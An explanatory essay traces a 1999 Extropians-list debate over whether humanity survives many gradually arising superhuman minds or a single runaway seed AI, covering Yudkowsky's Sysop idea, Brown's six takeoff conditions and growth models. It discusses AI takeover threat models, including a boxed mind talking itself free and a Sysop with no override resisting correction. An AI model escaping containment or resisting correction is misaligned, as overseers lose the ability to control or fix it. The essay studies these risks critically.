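# Could humanity survive a gradual rise of many superhuman minds, with no single dominant AI?

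## What did Billy Brown argue in 1999?

A superhuman mind is one that can outdo any human at practically every intellectual task. People who expect such minds to exist disagree about how they would arrive. Some expect a single machine to improve itself very fast and end up without a rival. Others expect many superhuman minds to appear over a longer time and in different places, with none ever getting far enough ahead to rule the rest. Writers on AI now call this second scenario a multipolar future, and the question is whether ordinary humans would survive in it.

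Billy Brown thought they would, and in March 1999 he posted an argument for this view on the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for people who took radical technology seriously. His five-paragraph post relies on ideas his readers already shared.

### The list and its vocabulary

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 to promote transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of body and mind. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thinks the institute's mailing list may have mattered more than its conferences. He says the quality of the postings varied ("putting it mildly"), but the best were well ahead of anything in books or journals. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable archive, counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years.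 The regulars included Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working out how to build a self-improving AI. The institute's creed was fairly libertarian in those years, with "spontaneous order" among its principles, so a society of many minds with nobody in charge probably sounded less alarming there than elsewhere.

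The list's central idea was the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which minds greater than human begin to drive progress and our old models of the future stop working. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. He pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at all such activities could design a still better machine. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which a system makes itself or its successors more intelligent at increasing speed.

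Extropians called the beings that would emerge from this process Powers. The word comes from Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Sandberg's *Word Page*, a glossary from the period, defines a Power as "a posthuman entity of tremendous intelligence and capability". Any mind vastly more capable than any human counts as a Power, whether it started as an AI, an enhanced person or a person copied into a computer. A transhuman mind is more capable than any present human but need not be a Power.

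The list's members used "ultratechnology" to mean technology far beyond the present, including superhuman intelligence, molecular nanotechnology and uploading. Eric Drexler had described molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Yudkowsky (2001), in a post on *Transhumanist Definitions*, explains it as building large objects to exact molecular specifications by controlling where each reactant goes. In theory, a machine that did this could make almost anything, including a copy of itself, so its owner could soon have a great many machines. Bostrom's history breaks uploading into three steps: scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running a model of the whole network on a powerful computer. If it works, the person's mind exists as software, with memory and personality intact. Members called such a person an upload.

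Most of Brown's argument relies on two more terms. Intelligence enhancement, or "IE" in the posts, means making an existing mind, human or machine, more intelligent. A seed AI starts at or below human level, and its makers design it to rewrite itself repeatedly, using each gain to make the next, until it is far more capable. Yudkowsky had been promoting the idea for some time. In *Coding A Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced his design notes to the list and offered "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" as one alternative title.

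The last term is "singleton", which Bostrom (1998) defined during the list's debate about Vinge in September 1998 as "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by physics and by standards it sets for itself. The small "p" is important because he did not necessarily mean one mind. Two months later, in *Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones, and could even have the goal of letting everyone pursue their own aims without coercion. In today's terms, a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can be one mind or an agreement among many parties.

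### The coin flip and the fork

Brown joined an argument about who should become a Power first. A poster named den Otter held that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, and that a rational person would delay the Singularity until he could go through it himself. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, answered that if everyone reasoned this way they would all sabotage one another, and that delay made a "killing war" more likely. He preferred the risk of a Power to the risk of runaway nanotechnology, and he wanted an AI Power as soon as possible.

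He did not claim the odds were good. Later that day Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that how the Powers would treat us was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". But he added that, even allowing for everything that had to go right beforehand, this coin flip gave humanity about ten times the chance of all other happy outcomes combined. Den Otter (1999) quotes a message in which Yudkowsky had put our overall chance at 30 percent at most. Together, the two figures imply a chance of at most about 3 percent for all the other happy outcomes.

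Brown (1999) disputed that 3 percent the next morning in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, giving humanity "a very good chance" of surviving ultratechnology even if no seed AI succeeded early. His reasons were that the technology would come in a progression that "looks like something humans could cope with", and that Powers would emerge so gradually "that there would never be a single invincible individual".

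He then considered what would happen if somebody did build a seed AI. His answer depended on how hard it would be to enhance intelligence.

Brown argued that if self-improvement is easy, a seed AI can quickly turn itself into a Power without help. He expected such a mind to move past nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he could not see it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Three days later, after Bostrom had asked why even a slight gain from our atoms would not be reason enough to take them, Brown (1999) gave more detail. He supposed that a superintelligence would convert a few cubic meters of matter into a computer within hours and move in. It might then think 10^12 times faster than a human, so one day of moving matter would feel like nearly three billion years of waiting. He therefore expected it to leave the rest of the Earth alone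 and go elsewhere, either into some custom-made physics or to a place with more extreme conditions, such as the surface of a neutron star.

If enhancement is instead hard, Brown wrote, there will never be a single Power. Transhuman minds of several kinds will form a society and work together on improving themselves. He regarded this as a repeat of his first scenario, with faster change and "even less chance of disaster". He did not say why faster change would be less dangerous. The claim is odd, because two paragraphs earlier he had based his optimism on change being slow. Perhaps he thought a quicker transition would leave less time for accidents.

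Brown concluded from the two branches that anything that speeds up progress is good, especially progress on IE, because people will keep dying until we reach "practical immortality". Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion, and Brown opened by remarking how interesting it was to get there from a completely different direction. They disagreed about nearly all the reasons for it. Yudkowsky wanted speed because he thought the alternatives were so bad, while Brown wanted it because he thought no outcome was very bad. Brown's argument works only if both branches are safe and hurrying doesn't make either one less safe.

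That autumn, in *RE: Singularity?*, Brown (1999) returned to the question of whether AI would advance slowly or quickly, and argued that the answer depends on how comprehensible intelligence is. If intelligence needs opaque structures that humans cannot make sense of, AI "creeps along at a modest rate" and people who have enhanced themselves may well keep control. If fairly comprehensible programming is enough, a sentient AI can understand its own workings, and humanity has essentially no chance of keeping up. He thought the slow case was somewhat more likely and that our decisions had no effect on which case we get. But by then he also wanted "insurance" against the fast case. He hoped to be among the people building the AI, or paying for it, so that "we won't screw things up". That is hard to reconcile with his confidence in March that a runaway AI would lose interest in us.

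Leitl (1999), another regular, replied that progress could be fast even if intelligence remained opaque. Evolution produced intelligence without anyone understanding how it works, and a greatly accelerated artificial evolution might do the same, so AI could arrive long before anyone managed to seriously enhance a human being. If Leitl was right, Brown was wrong to tie the speed of progress to how well people understand intelligence.

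### The upload with plenty of company

Brown gave his best reason for expecting many minds instead of one in an earlier message. Yudkowsky (1999) had worried about "some first-stage transhuman running amuck". Brown (1999) asked why anyone should fear a human upload. On the best theory of the day, the brain was a huge mass of interconnected neural nets, and a person who became software would have no idea how to improve it. By the time he had finished his "first primitive neurohack", a direct modification of his brain to make it smarter, he would have "lots of uploaded company".

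Brown said the same of a seed AI modeled closely on the brain. He allowed that Yudkowsky's design was different because it included a module for writing code and had an architecture that a mind could understand with reasonable effort. Anything without that simplicity would still improve exponentially, but along a much flatter curve.

Sandberg (1999) answered, "Exactly." He thought that talk of Powers lacked what the writer Lyle Burkhead called calibration, or checking ideas against reality. Sandberg argued that technology does not necessarily jump and that economics always constrains it. He added that people tend to act together, so if somebody has a piece of technology or knowledge, very likely many others have it or are close. Brown (1999) welcomed the support but complained that Burkhead made sweeping statements about fields he knew nothing about. Sandberg's argument does not depend on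 Burkhead, however. It rests on the ordinary history of invention, so its strength depends on how well that history applies to a technology that might improve itself.

In *Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) thought the brain would be even harder to decipher than Brown supposed, but he did not expect others to join the first upload in time. Compared with a computer, a brain uses a great deal of memory for its processing power. A machine with enough memory to hold a brain would therefore have processing power to spare, and the first upload would run at "days per second, or even years per second" before he had improved himself at all. At one day per second, a month's lead would give him about seven thousand years to work alone. Yudkowsky added that uploading would require nanotechnology so advanced that one person in a lab could already use it to destroy the world or to write a seed AI.

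In *RE: Upgrading*, Brown (1999) argued that running an uploaded person faster would not make them smarter, and that too much speed would drive them mad from isolation. A faster upload might do the work of ten or a hundred people, but Brown thought this would not endanger the human race. He therefore still expected a fairly large number of uploads to exist before any of them started a cycle of enhancement.

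Vinge's essay partly supports both Brown and Yudkowsky. Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of better quality, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. That favors Brown, as does Vinge's guess that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. But Vinge also thought that a mind running a million times faster than its jailers would find a way to talk itself free within some years of its own time. A year at that speed lasts about half a minute, so the mind would escape long before it burned out. Brown also considered a much slower mind than Yudkowsky did. His worker runs at a hundred times normal speed, while Yudkowsky's lives a day every second, which is 86,400 times normal speed. Brown's answer holds only if isolation keeps uploads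 from running anywhere near that fast.

By July, Brown had another reason to think that a superhuman mind would not be alone. He argued that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized and that neural interfaces would come first. *longevity vs singularity* (den Otter, 1999) quotes his prediction that by the time a complete upload is possible, a significant fraction of the population will already be "running mostly in software". On that view, there is no first upload to worry about, because a large part of humanity moves into software gradually.

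### The argument in steps

Brown's claim that we would survive takes up two sentences of his post, and it needs more steps than he wrote down. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Growth is gradual. Powers arrive in many steps, slowly enough for others to observe and respond to each one. Brown states this, on the condition that no seed AI takes off early.
2. Gradual growth preserves parity, a state in which no Power could defeat all the others combined. Brown states this as well, in his remark about the invincible individual, but the post offers no argument for it.
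3. Equals restrain one another. Brown leaves this unstated.
4. That restraint protects humans. Brown leaves this unstated too.
5. Humans can handle the technology in the meantime. Brown states this without defending it.

If all five hold, humanity has a very good chance.

The second premise has to rule out what Bostrom and others would later call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. Brown's argument does not do this. He moves from "a seed AI cannot become a Power by itself in a short time" to "there is never going to be a single Power", but an AI that takes a year to become a Power, with its nearest rival eighteen months behind, fits neither case. The lone upload and Sandberg's remark about close rivals are meant to address such cases, but they show at most that rivals would be near in time. Whether a rival six months behind is also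 nearly as strong depends on how fast the leader is growing.

Arguments of this kind usually support the third premise by appealing to mutual deterrence, in which nobody attacks because everyone expects unacceptable retaliation. Brown never mentions deterrence. He denies only that any individual would be invincible, which leaves open a coalition of Powers that nobody could resist. It also leaves open a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, which the Powers could create by agreement without one of them defeating the rest. And a Power that couldn't beat its peers might still be able to defeat humans easily.

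Brown may not have noticed the gap at the fourth premise, because he seems to have counted humans among the future Powers. His transhuman society contains "different kinds" of minds. In his September post enhanced humans stay in charge, and in his July post much of the population is already half in software. If "we" are members of the society, we get whatever protection its members give one another, and Brown doesn't need to explain why Powers would protect bystanders. This reading makes the argument stronger, but it depends on human enhancement keeping pace with AI, which Leitl doubted, and it does not cover people who cannot or will not upgrade.

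Brown had not always been so sure of the fifth premise. In January 1999, *Major Technologies* (Brown, 1999) listed plausible scenarios for the coming century, the second of which was "Nanotech Doomsday". In that scenario, automated engineering proves much easier than nanotechnology, so computers can design advanced nanotechnology years before the first general-purpose assembler, the machine that could build the designs, exists. When the assembler comes, the designs are ready, and the first nanotechnology overturns the whole social and political order at once. Chaos and war probably follow, and there "may or may not be survivors". The scenario involves no Power. The damage comes from a sudden jump in what humans can build, so the gradual progress that Brown counted on would have to hold for tools and weapons as well as for minds.

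## How could one seed AI take over, and why did some hope it would?

Brown was optimistic about a gradual future as long as nobody got a seed AI to take off early. He took the possibility of a takeoff seriously enough to work out how one would go, and Yudkowsky was trying to cause one. Both built on an argument I. J. Good made in the 1960s.

### From Good's argument to a feedback loop

Good broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good (1962) imagined engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and could reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

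Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Good called it the last invention we need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. The documentary filmmaker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out that condition.

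Good's argument leaves out the size of each improvement. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which then improves on itself by a smaller margin, until the gains fade. Max More had a similar doubt. He was sure human-level AI would arrive, but not that it would lead straight to something drastically more intelligent.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it with a model of three quantities. Power is the amount of computing hardware the AI has. Efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, and a more intelligent AI can raise its efficiency by writing itself better code. Power stays roughly constant for months at a time, until the chip industry supplies better hardware or the AI becomes intelligent enough to improve it.

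The AI's path therefore depends on how much efficiency it gains from a small gain in intelligence, which Yudkowsky writes as de/di. Multiplying that by the intelligence gained per unit of efficiency gives r, the ratio of each gain in intelligence to the one before it. If r stays at 1/2, a first gain of 1 leads to further gains of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, for a total of 2. If it stays at 0.9, the total is 10. If it stays at 1 or above, the gains never shrink. Yudkowsky calls a point where de/di falls close to zero a bottleneck. At his "Transcend Point", each gain starts to produce another large enough to keep the process going. Later the AI can also raise its power by designing circuits or building nanotechnology.

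Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, the overall design of the mind. An AI that doesn't understand its own architecture can only tune the parts it already has. His example was Eurisko, an early self-modifying program that could not program new domains for itself. With that understanding, an AI could write itself new abilities. It would also have a great advantage as a programmer, because it could perceive code as directly as we perceive shapes. He compared it to the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the computer Deep Blue built into his head, able to wonder about a queen move and instantly check a million positions.

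Hardware was one reason he expected a jump instead of a steady climb. He thought the first seed AI might use hardware so inefficiently that it needed a hundred times the brain's computing power to be barely conscious. Once it learned to use hardware as well as the brain does, it would need only 1 percent of the machine to maintain its old level of intelligence and could use the other 99 percent to become more intelligent. His best guess was "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards". The snap would begin below human level, pass it quickly and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to build its own infrastructure fast.

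Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right, since all humans have about the same intelligence and every mind might get stuck at that level. But he answered that people do not rewire their own brains. Genes produce a subsystem that does the wiring, so human intelligence never feeds back into its own design. He also granted that an AI with less hardware to spare might stay at human level for up to ten years. This matters for Brown because ten years would give other groups time to build their own AIs.

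### Brown's six conditions

In January 1999 Brown expected hardware to match the brain several years before software did, so the first AI to get past its bottlenecks would have plenty of hardware waiting. He expected the takeoff from transhuman to superintelligent to last days at most. Within hours the AI would invent general-purpose assemblers, build one with somebody's automated lab equipment and move itself onto faster machinery. A few hours later it would be a full-grown Power.

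Sandberg thought this sounded like a "Hollywood meme" and listed the assumptions that Brown had left unsaid. Brown replied that he did not consider the scenario inevitable or even the most likely one. He thought it became a serious possibility only under six conditions:

1. Humans can build an AI that writes software as well as a human does.
2. The first such AI arrives after hardware much faster than the human mind, which he expected between 2010 and 2020.
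3. It arrives before human intelligence enhancement is well under way.
4. Beings far more intelligent than humans are possible.
5. Higher intelligence does not need an extraordinary explosion in computing power. Doubling intelligence might take two, ten or even a hundred times the speed, but not vastly more than that.
6. Slow, stupid beings with greater resources can defeat a smart, fast one, but the advantage they need grows exponentially with the gap in intelligence and speed. At some point no advantage is enough.

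Brown wrote of the six conditions, "Discard any one of these, and you no longer have a problem." If all six hold, the AI would first write code as a human would, but much faster, fitting years of programming into days or even minutes. Brown thought that people could still safely switch it off at this stage, but that the average researcher wouldn't. The AI would then work out how to use its hardware to think better instead of just faster, and would soon be far beyond human experience.

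That is true of condition 5. If each step up in intelligence needs vastly more computing power, the AI has to wait for hardware like everyone else. It is nearly true of condition 4. Without that condition there are no Powers to fear, but a great many human-level minds running at high speed could still be dangerous.

Removing one of the first three conditions helps less. Condition 1 requires human-level programming ability, but Yudkowsky's snap begins below human level, and Sandberg asked why human level should be critical when simpler systems might be able to improve themselves. Without condition 2, the AI starts on slow hardware and becomes dangerous when faster hardware arrives. Without condition 3, enhanced people are around, but one of them may be the first to begin runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued in March 2000 that the first transhuman to rewrite their own source code would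 end up as the only Power.

Condition 6 is about whether greater numbers can make up for lower intelligence. Brown gave no units or evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each step in the intelligence gap doubles the resources the weaker side needs. At ten steps it needs about a thousand times what the AI has, and at thirty steps about a billion times. Humanity might manage the first against an AI confined to one laboratory, but hardly the second. If the requirement grew only in proportion to the gap, thirty steps would require thirty times the AI's resources, and humanity would start with far more than that. But a capable AI would try to gather more resources, so dropping condition 6 mainly gives people more time to act.

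Sandberg doubted that intelligence matters so much compared with experience. Yudkowsky had asked how long a modern person, sent back a hundred thousand years, would take to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. Sandberg wondered how well he could build waterwheels and steam engines, and said any success would come from what he already knew rather than from genius. He added that defenders have the advantage of knowing their own system, and that they can run guard programs less intelligent than the intruder and cut the network connection. This is a good reason to doubt a takeover within hours, but it is less reassuring over months, when the AI has time to learn.

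Brown's exponential rule is also a problem for his gradual branch. With the same doubling, a Power seven steps ahead could beat a hundred equally equipped rivals combined, since 2^7 is 128. The rule is compatible with parity only if the gaps between Powers stay small.

Brown's six conditions are not enough to produce a runaway either. They cover the computing power a better mind needs but not the difficulty of designing one. Sandberg asked whether making an AI twice as intelligent takes half the effort, the same effort, twice the effort or the effort squared. If the design work becomes quadratically harder, the AI's progress keeps slowing even when it devotes everything to the job. The list also has no condition about rivals. Yudkowsky remarked that the first crystal wins in a supersaturated solution, but Sandberg replied that none can grow in a solution full of small crystals.

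A list of conditions like Brown's can make a takeover look less likely than it is. If each of the six conditions has an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only about 26 percent. But that figure measures the danger only if the failure of any one condition would make us safe. For several of them, failure would just change when the takeoff happens or who starts it.

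### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

Yudkowsky gave the AI route an even chance of turning out well, and in January 2000 he explained why he thought the other routes were much worse. He argued that humanity would sooner or later either destroy the planet or encounter something smarter than itself. Without Powers, or superhuman minds, a war fought with nanotechnology would wipe out humanity. Uploading would come too late to prevent that war, whereas an AI could run on Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was planning. Trying to become the first Power yourself was unlikely to succeed and probably useless even if it did, because a transformation that could destroy your concern for others could equally destroy your concern for yourself.

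He gave even odds mostly because he was uncertain about ethics. He thought there might be an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover, whatever goals it started with. Yudkowsky described this as reasoning that all of us would inevitably accept if we were smart enough. If no such morality existed, the mind might keep the goals its makers had given it. Either way, he didn't believe anybody could coerce it.

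By March 2000, Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed that 10 to 70 percent was a reasonable range for the AI route's chance of success. Yudkowsky gave uploading 0.1 percent at best. Den Otter said that anyone facing an operation with the AI route's odds would want a cryonics team standing by at the hospital, and that the Singularity allowed no backups. Yudkowsky agreed but replied, "So what?", because he thought the AI route was still the best chance that his actions could affect.

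If one accepts the numbers, this is a good reason to prefer AI to uploading, but not yet a reason to hurry. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50 percent today, and a year's delay brings a 5 percent risk of some other catastrophe. Waiting is worthwhile if the year's work raises the chance of a good outcome above 52.6 percent. Yudkowsky treated the outcome as largely fixed by facts about the universe, so he saw little to gain from an extra year of preparation.

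Like Brown, he also counted the people who would die during a delay, 150,000 every day. In Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on an online debate among old list members, More still makes this argument, warning that aging will kill everyone now alive unless something like AI prevents it. The deaths are real, but even a small reduction in extinction risk could justify a delay. With six billion people alive, as there were in 2000, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 60 million expected deaths, or 400 days of ordinary mortality. A year's delay would therefore be worth it if it cut the risk by one point, even if we ignore everyone not yet born.

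### The Sysop

Yudkowsky also wanted the first Power to begin with good instructions, in case there was no objective morality to discover. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a computer for its users. It would let people upload and become more intelligent, and it would stop them from harming one another. To do this, it would have to stay smarter than any of them and have either overwhelming physical defenses or control over everyone's access to the outside world. If it controlled access, every action would go through a "Sysop API", a set of requests that the Sysop could carry out or refuse.

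In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined that under a Sysop you could do whatever you liked with your own matter, but if you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house, you would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop might offer each person a six-billionth of the Solar System, or the option to stay on Earth as an ordinary human. He thought life under a Sysop would feel no less free than life as the only Power, except to someone who wanted to violate other people's rights.

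The Sysop was partly an answer to den Otter, who wanted to upload with a small group and rely on deterrence afterward. Yudkowsky argued that if attack beats defense, a thousand new Powers would fight until one was left. The winner would gain little, because a thousand times as much mass wouldn't bring it a thousand times as much fun. The Powers should all prefer a peace treaty, but none of them could trust a human-derived mind to enforce it. They would therefore write a neutral enforcer, which would be a Sysop. In Bostrom's terms, they would have created a singleton by agreement.

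*Creating Friendly AI* also argues against having many independent AIs. Suppose each new AI becomes the operating system of its own community once it passes human level. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually an evil aggressor appears and devours everybody without perfect defenses. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new AI has a 2 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one passes 50 percent at the 35th AI and reaches 87 percent by the hundredth. Perfect defenses would create another problem, because nobody could rescue people whose community's ruler tortured them.

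The comparison with cards assumes that one aggressor is enough. But the earlier AIs would have had longer to grow, and they might defeat a hostile newcomer or inspect new AIs before those became dangerous. Yudkowsky could reply that a group of AIs with that much control over everyone else is effectively a Sysop. Brown's position would then require a group of equals to police new AIs without one of the group taking charge.

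Den Otter mainly asked who would monitor the Sysop. He compared the Sysop to a government that puts a behavior-correcting chip in every citizen, which few list members would have welcomed. Yudkowsky answered that people rightly fear powerful humans because evolution made humans corruptible, but that an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it because he thought the social anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of not having one. He wrote that if the Sysop didn't turn on people in the first few hours, they would be safe forever.

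Others were uneasy too. When Yudkowsky said in 1999 that Zyvex should conquer the world as soon as it had nanotechnology, to keep "bad guys" from getting there first, another member replied that control freaks like him were the scariest thing about the future. In 2001, Jim Fehlinger suggested that a Sysop might mutate over the ages and need correction. Yudkowsky replied that a catastrophe big enough to break the arrangement was totally implausible. By that December, however, he was calling the Sysop a prediction rather than a decision, and saying that the first friendly superintelligence would judge whether anyone needed one.

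### Bostrom's reply about the atoms

Brown saw no need for a Sysop because he expected a runaway AI to ignore us. Bostrom objected that if the AI would benefit from our atoms, "however slightly", we could all die unless somebody had made sure it was ethical.

An AI that places no value on human life has reason to take the atoms whenever the gain exceeds the effort of collecting them, even if people die. Brown replied that such a fast mind would not put up with the delay. But it could leave self-copying machines to take the Earth apart while it thought about something else or went elsewhere. Brown's guess also had to hold for any kind of mind somebody might build. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* had already considered that superintelligences might escape our universe and leave us untouched, and gave the idea only a "moderate probability".

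Brown also replied that he expected a superintelligence to invent its own ethics, and thought it more likely to be right than we are. This accepts Bostrom's point that our survival depends on the AI's ethics, but assumes those ethics will turn out well without our help. Two months earlier Brown had been more careful, writing that people had better make sure a seed AI "grows up sane", since it would decide all our fates.

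Small stakes can also work in our favor, because an AI with the resources of a solar system or more would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone. Even a faint concern for people might then be enough to save us. Yudkowsky suggested in 1999 that Powers might devote an octillionth of their resources to running humans if killing us would scare other species away from their own Singularity. Bostrom's reply therefore shows that an AI could be deadly if it were indifferent to us, but leaves open whether it would be.

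His reply refutes Brown's reassurance about the sudden case but not about the gradual one. In the sudden case, the AI can act on a slight preference because nobody can stop it. Among Powers of similar strength, one that began taking the Earth apart might meet resistance from others who wanted it intact or wanted it for themselves, and a slight gain would not be worth a war. But the motive would remain, so Brown still has to show that the other Powers would object, and that their objections would protect people rather than only determine which Power gets the atoms.

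Brown does lose his argument for hurrying, which needed both branches to be safe.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gradually gave up the idea that a superintelligence would be naturally benevolent. In September 2000 he still wrote that, all else being equal, a superintelligence "should be friendly". By June 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he was treating benevolence as something programmers had to design. He used "Friendly AI" for a system that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, and he wanted it to understand the purpose of its goals well enough to correct its makers' mistakes. He thought an unfriendly transhuman AI would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if its makers locked it in a basement with only a text terminal, so programmers had to make an AI friendly before it passed human level.

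Yudkowsky even designed a brake. In his example, a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself per day would stop improving itself and call its programmers after 50,000 improvements without human review. At 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. He called this makeshift but thought every self-improving system should have it. Yet he saw no good reason for a truly friendly AI not to race to superintelligence at full speed, because he believed that power could corrupt only humans. In his later essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes his 2001 self as fighting a "rearguard action". He kept raising the probability of the bad scenario and finding new reasons for the same plan, without ever saying that he had been wrong.

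In December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He blamed his long argument with people who claimed that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought they were wrong about humans, but arguing against them had led him to a false view about AI. He now considered Friendly AI harder than AI itself, because its builders could use only methods whose workings they understood. He expected an AI built without that extra work to turn the solar system into paperclips. He still saw a race, but now mainly between Friendly AI and any other self-improving AI that somebody might hack together first.

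Yudkowsky states his present position in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Mindplex, he now sees Friendly AI as a failed project because nobody can look inside today's large language models and learn why they act as they do. At the January 2026 debate, he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that broke the rules. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. The debate also covered enhancing human brains so that people develop alongside AI, which is close to the society Brown had hoped for.

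Yudkowsky still believes, as he did in 1999, that the first superintelligence will probably determine humanity's fate. But he then gave it about a 50% chance of treating us well, and now gives it almost none. At those odds, there is no advantage in building it first, so he now advises stopping development instead of hurrying it.

Good changed his mind too. Barrat found biographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. That worry applies to many rivals as much as to a single runaway machine, so it also counts against Brown's gradual branch.

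### One protector or many

A single protective AI, or Sysop, could end an arms race that a group of Powers could at best keep under control. Den Otter thought the group would keep it under control, arguing that if deterrence can work for "highly irrational monkeys", it should work for rational Powers. He would rather fight a thousand peers than one vastly superior mind. Yudkowsky gave a 20 to 40 percent chance that a standoff between Powers would be physically stable once it existed. But he did not see how they could reach it, since they would all have to grow in step, with none able to strike first at any point along the way. A Sysop avoids this problem because its makers have to succeed only once, and after that no new weapon or hostile mind can start a war.

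But nobody could fix an error in the design of that one AI. A Sysop with slightly wrong goals could resist correction as easily as it resists aggressors. Yudkowsky hoped for a design in which small mistakes wouldn't matter, but his plan had no override, and by his own account people would learn within a few hours whether it had worked. He no longer thinks anyone can build such an AI with present methods, which is a strong reason not to rely on one.

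With many AIs there are more chances for something to go wrong, but each failure may do less damage. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being hostile. If one AI rules the world, humanity survives 90 percent of the time. If there are a hundred, about ten will be hostile, and the rest must contain all of them. If they have a 99 percent chance of containing each hostile AI, humanity's chance of survival is also about 90 percent. If that falls to 90 percent, humanity's chance falls to 37 percent. Brown's many Powers would have to be extremely reliable at restraining one another just to match the safety of a single AI with a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

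This calculation assumes that the AIs fail independently. When den Otter suggested several Sysops for redundancy, Yudkowsky replied that many individuals with the same architecture was "asking for trouble". AIs with a common design might all turn out friendly or all turn out hostile. A hundred of them would then be no safer than one, because if they were hostile, there would be no friendly ones to contain them.

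## Would machine intelligence grow gradually?

A world of many Powers can come about only if no single AI becomes dominant first, so Brown's argument starts from the claim that growth would be gradual. People use "gradual" to mean at least three things. Growth is stepwise if it consists of many small improvements, with no large leaps. It is slow if it takes many years. It is manageable if governments, companies and other institutions have time to notice each stage and respond before the next.

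Growth can happen in small steps and still be too fast to manage. Suppose an AI improves itself in steps of 1 percent, so that about seventy steps double its ability. The first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The tenth then takes about 17 hours. The AI's ability would rise along a smooth curve, but a parliament would have too little time to do anything useful between the ninth doubling and the tenth.

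Whether growth is manageable depends on institutions as well as technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that hardly mentioned them. The act came into force in August 2024. Even with changes spread over three years, the technology moved too fast for that process. American stock exchanges, however, cope with crashes that unfold in minutes, because they halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough.

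Brown's case depended on growth being manageable, because he expected people to cope with each stage. Most arguments for gradual growth, then and since, have been that it would be stepwise or slow, rather than that it would be manageable.

### A growth equation

A simple equation describes what is at stake:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. A 1 percent rise in I raises dI/dt by about r percent. This r differs from the one in Yudkowsky's 1998 model, which compared the size of one gain with the next. A more intelligent system does research faster, which raises r, but the easy improvements are found first and the remaining ones are harder to find, which lowers it.

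Each doubling of intelligence takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is below 1, the doublings slow down. If r equals 1, they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, they speed up, and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, would take if the first took a year.

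| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | about 5.8 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years |

Nothing physical reaches infinity, so r must eventually fall as the system approaches the limits of its hardware or of possible programs, and the equation can describe only part of the system's growth.

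All four cases produce smooth curves, so we can infer little about r from steady small improvements. Growth can also be fast even if r is below 1, because its speed depends on c as well. If the first doubling took a day instead of a year, the slowest case in the table would reach its thousandfold increase in 75 days.

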